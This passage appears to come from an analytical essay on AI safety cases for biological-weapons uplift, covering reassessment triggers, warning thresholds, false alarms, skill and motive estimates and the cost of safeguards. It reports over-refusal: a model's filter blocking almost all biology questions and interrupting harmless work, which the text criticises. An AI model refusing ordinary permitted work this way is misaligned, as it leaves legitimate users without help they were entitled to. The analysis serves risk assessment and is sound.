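*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases that focus on the moment of release. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Otherwise the safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms an earlier decision.

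For an expertise claim, the developer can list in advance the events that would require a new assessment:

- Novices complete a harmless stand-in task more often than an agreed limit.
- Somebody releases a tool, kit or service that does the difficult part.
- A court or an official investigator finds that an untrained person has caused the harm.
- The developer discovers that its safeguards have failed.

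The arrival of an easy tool is a better signal than a court case, because it can come years before the first recorded misuse, while a court case would come last and might be too late. A novice trial needs enough participants to detect the change that worries the assessor, and the 2025 laboratory trial had too few.

The highest capability thresholds are a poor trigger on their own. To show that a model has crossed one, a developer would need evidence that it can help someone complete a whole weapons project, and nobody can ethically test that. To conclude that it hasn't, the developer only has to point to one step the model still does badly. The result can therefore lean towards "not crossed" even if everyone is honest.

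Intermediate warning levels would be based on things developers can measure, such as how long a harmless task takes with the model or how many of the model's mistakes an expert has to correct. In a hypothetical example, a developer might tighten its filters when the average plan contains fewer than five serious mistakes, and add its full protections when there are fewer than two. Evidence about one part of a project would then be enough to require action, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing.

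More warning levels also mean more false alarms. If a developer watches ten independent measures and each has a 5% chance of triggering by accident, the chance that at least one will is 40%. It makes sense for the developer to quickly repeat the test after the first alarm, and to impose burdensome restrictions only if the repeat confirms the result.

The developer also needs to know how quickly it must respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if all of a model's safeguards suddenly failed. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work, so a rule requiring the developer to fix the problem within one month was fast enough. They warn that one month would be too slow if an attacker could do serious harm in a few days.

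An assessor can run the same exercise for the skill barrier by supposing that an easy-to-use tool appears tomorrow. But although a developer can repair its own filters, it can't withdraw a tool that someone else has released. If another company's model removes the skill barrier, the developer can only stop relying on the barrier and strengthen any other protections.

### Do software cases say anything about weapons?

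The historical record comes mostly from software, so it may be a poor guide to weapons. The estimated rate at which physical barriers fall is based on only three cases and could be anywhere from 0.1% to 24% a year, so the chance that such a barrier lasts five years could be anywhere from 30% to more than 99%.

The record varies too widely to show whether a particular weapons barrier will last. Direct tests of the task, when they exist, should count for much more than the record. But the record is a reason for an assessor to ask for an end date on the claim, and to ask whether one expert could do the hard part for everyone else.

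Claims about novices also leave out attackers who already have the skill. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, who argue that AI companies focus too much on the lone terrorist and neglect states and organised groups. The assessor needs a separate estimate of how much the model speeds up or improves experts' work.

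### When skill and motive are linked

In the worked estimate, newcomers are as likely as experts to want to do harm, but the two groups may differ. Amodei suggests that experts are less inclined to do harm. Righetti assumes the opposite about the rare wish to cause an epidemic. He estimates that 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a given year, ten times the rate for science and engineering graduates without AI. He argues that biologists are more aware of the possibility and that people are more likely to try something if they expect to succeed.

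The disagreement changes the result a great deal. In the worked estimate, newcomers who succeed 1% of the time raise the total to 11 successes per 1,000 years if they are as likely as experts to want to do harm. The total is 100 if they are ten times as likely, and 2 if they are a tenth as likely.

Motive can also change when a task becomes easier. Righetti assumes that the share of graduates who would try doubles once AI can help them. Since nobody has good data on any of this, an assessor should calculate the risk with and without that increase and see whether the decision changes.

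A related argument is that attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, so spreading the skill would do little harm. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that technical limits have been the main reason, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Its author admits that the estimates rely on "vibes and heuristics". The rarity of attacks fits both explanations, so it doesn't justify assuming that almost nobody would try.

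### The cost of too little weight

An assessor could avoid all these difficulties by ignoring the skill barrier and demanding safeguards against everyone. But safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. If one biology question in a million comes from somebody planning an attack, a filter that wrongly blocks just 1% of harmless questions will block about 10,000 of them for every dangerous one it could catch. (The numbers are again invented.)

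When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that its filter couldn't yet separate harmless questions from dangerous ones precisely enough. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users had harmless work stopped partway through. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, saying his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's models, partly because of these interruptions. If such users switch to a model with weaker safeguards, blocking harmless work may reduce safety, though there are no figures on how often that happens.

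In August 2026, Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85% by rewriting the filter's rules with advice from experts and retraining it. People could then get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use the model for much of their work. The 85% figure doesn't measure how much useful research the remaining restrictions prevent.

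Anthropic's answer for those researchers is to check who they are. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes a programme, set up with the US government, that gives vetted life scientists a version of the model with filters designed for professional research. The company had enrolled the first participants by then, but only organisations in the United States could use the model. Vetting reduces the burden on legitimate experts, but a trained scientist with bad intentions might pass the checks, so it relies on the premise that skilled people seldom want to do harm.

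Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious assessments risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. A developer can limit this risk by matching each safeguard to the barrier it replaces. If novices already know the basic facts and struggle only with the later stages of a project, blocking help with schoolwork adds little protection, but blocking detailed help with those stages may add a lot.
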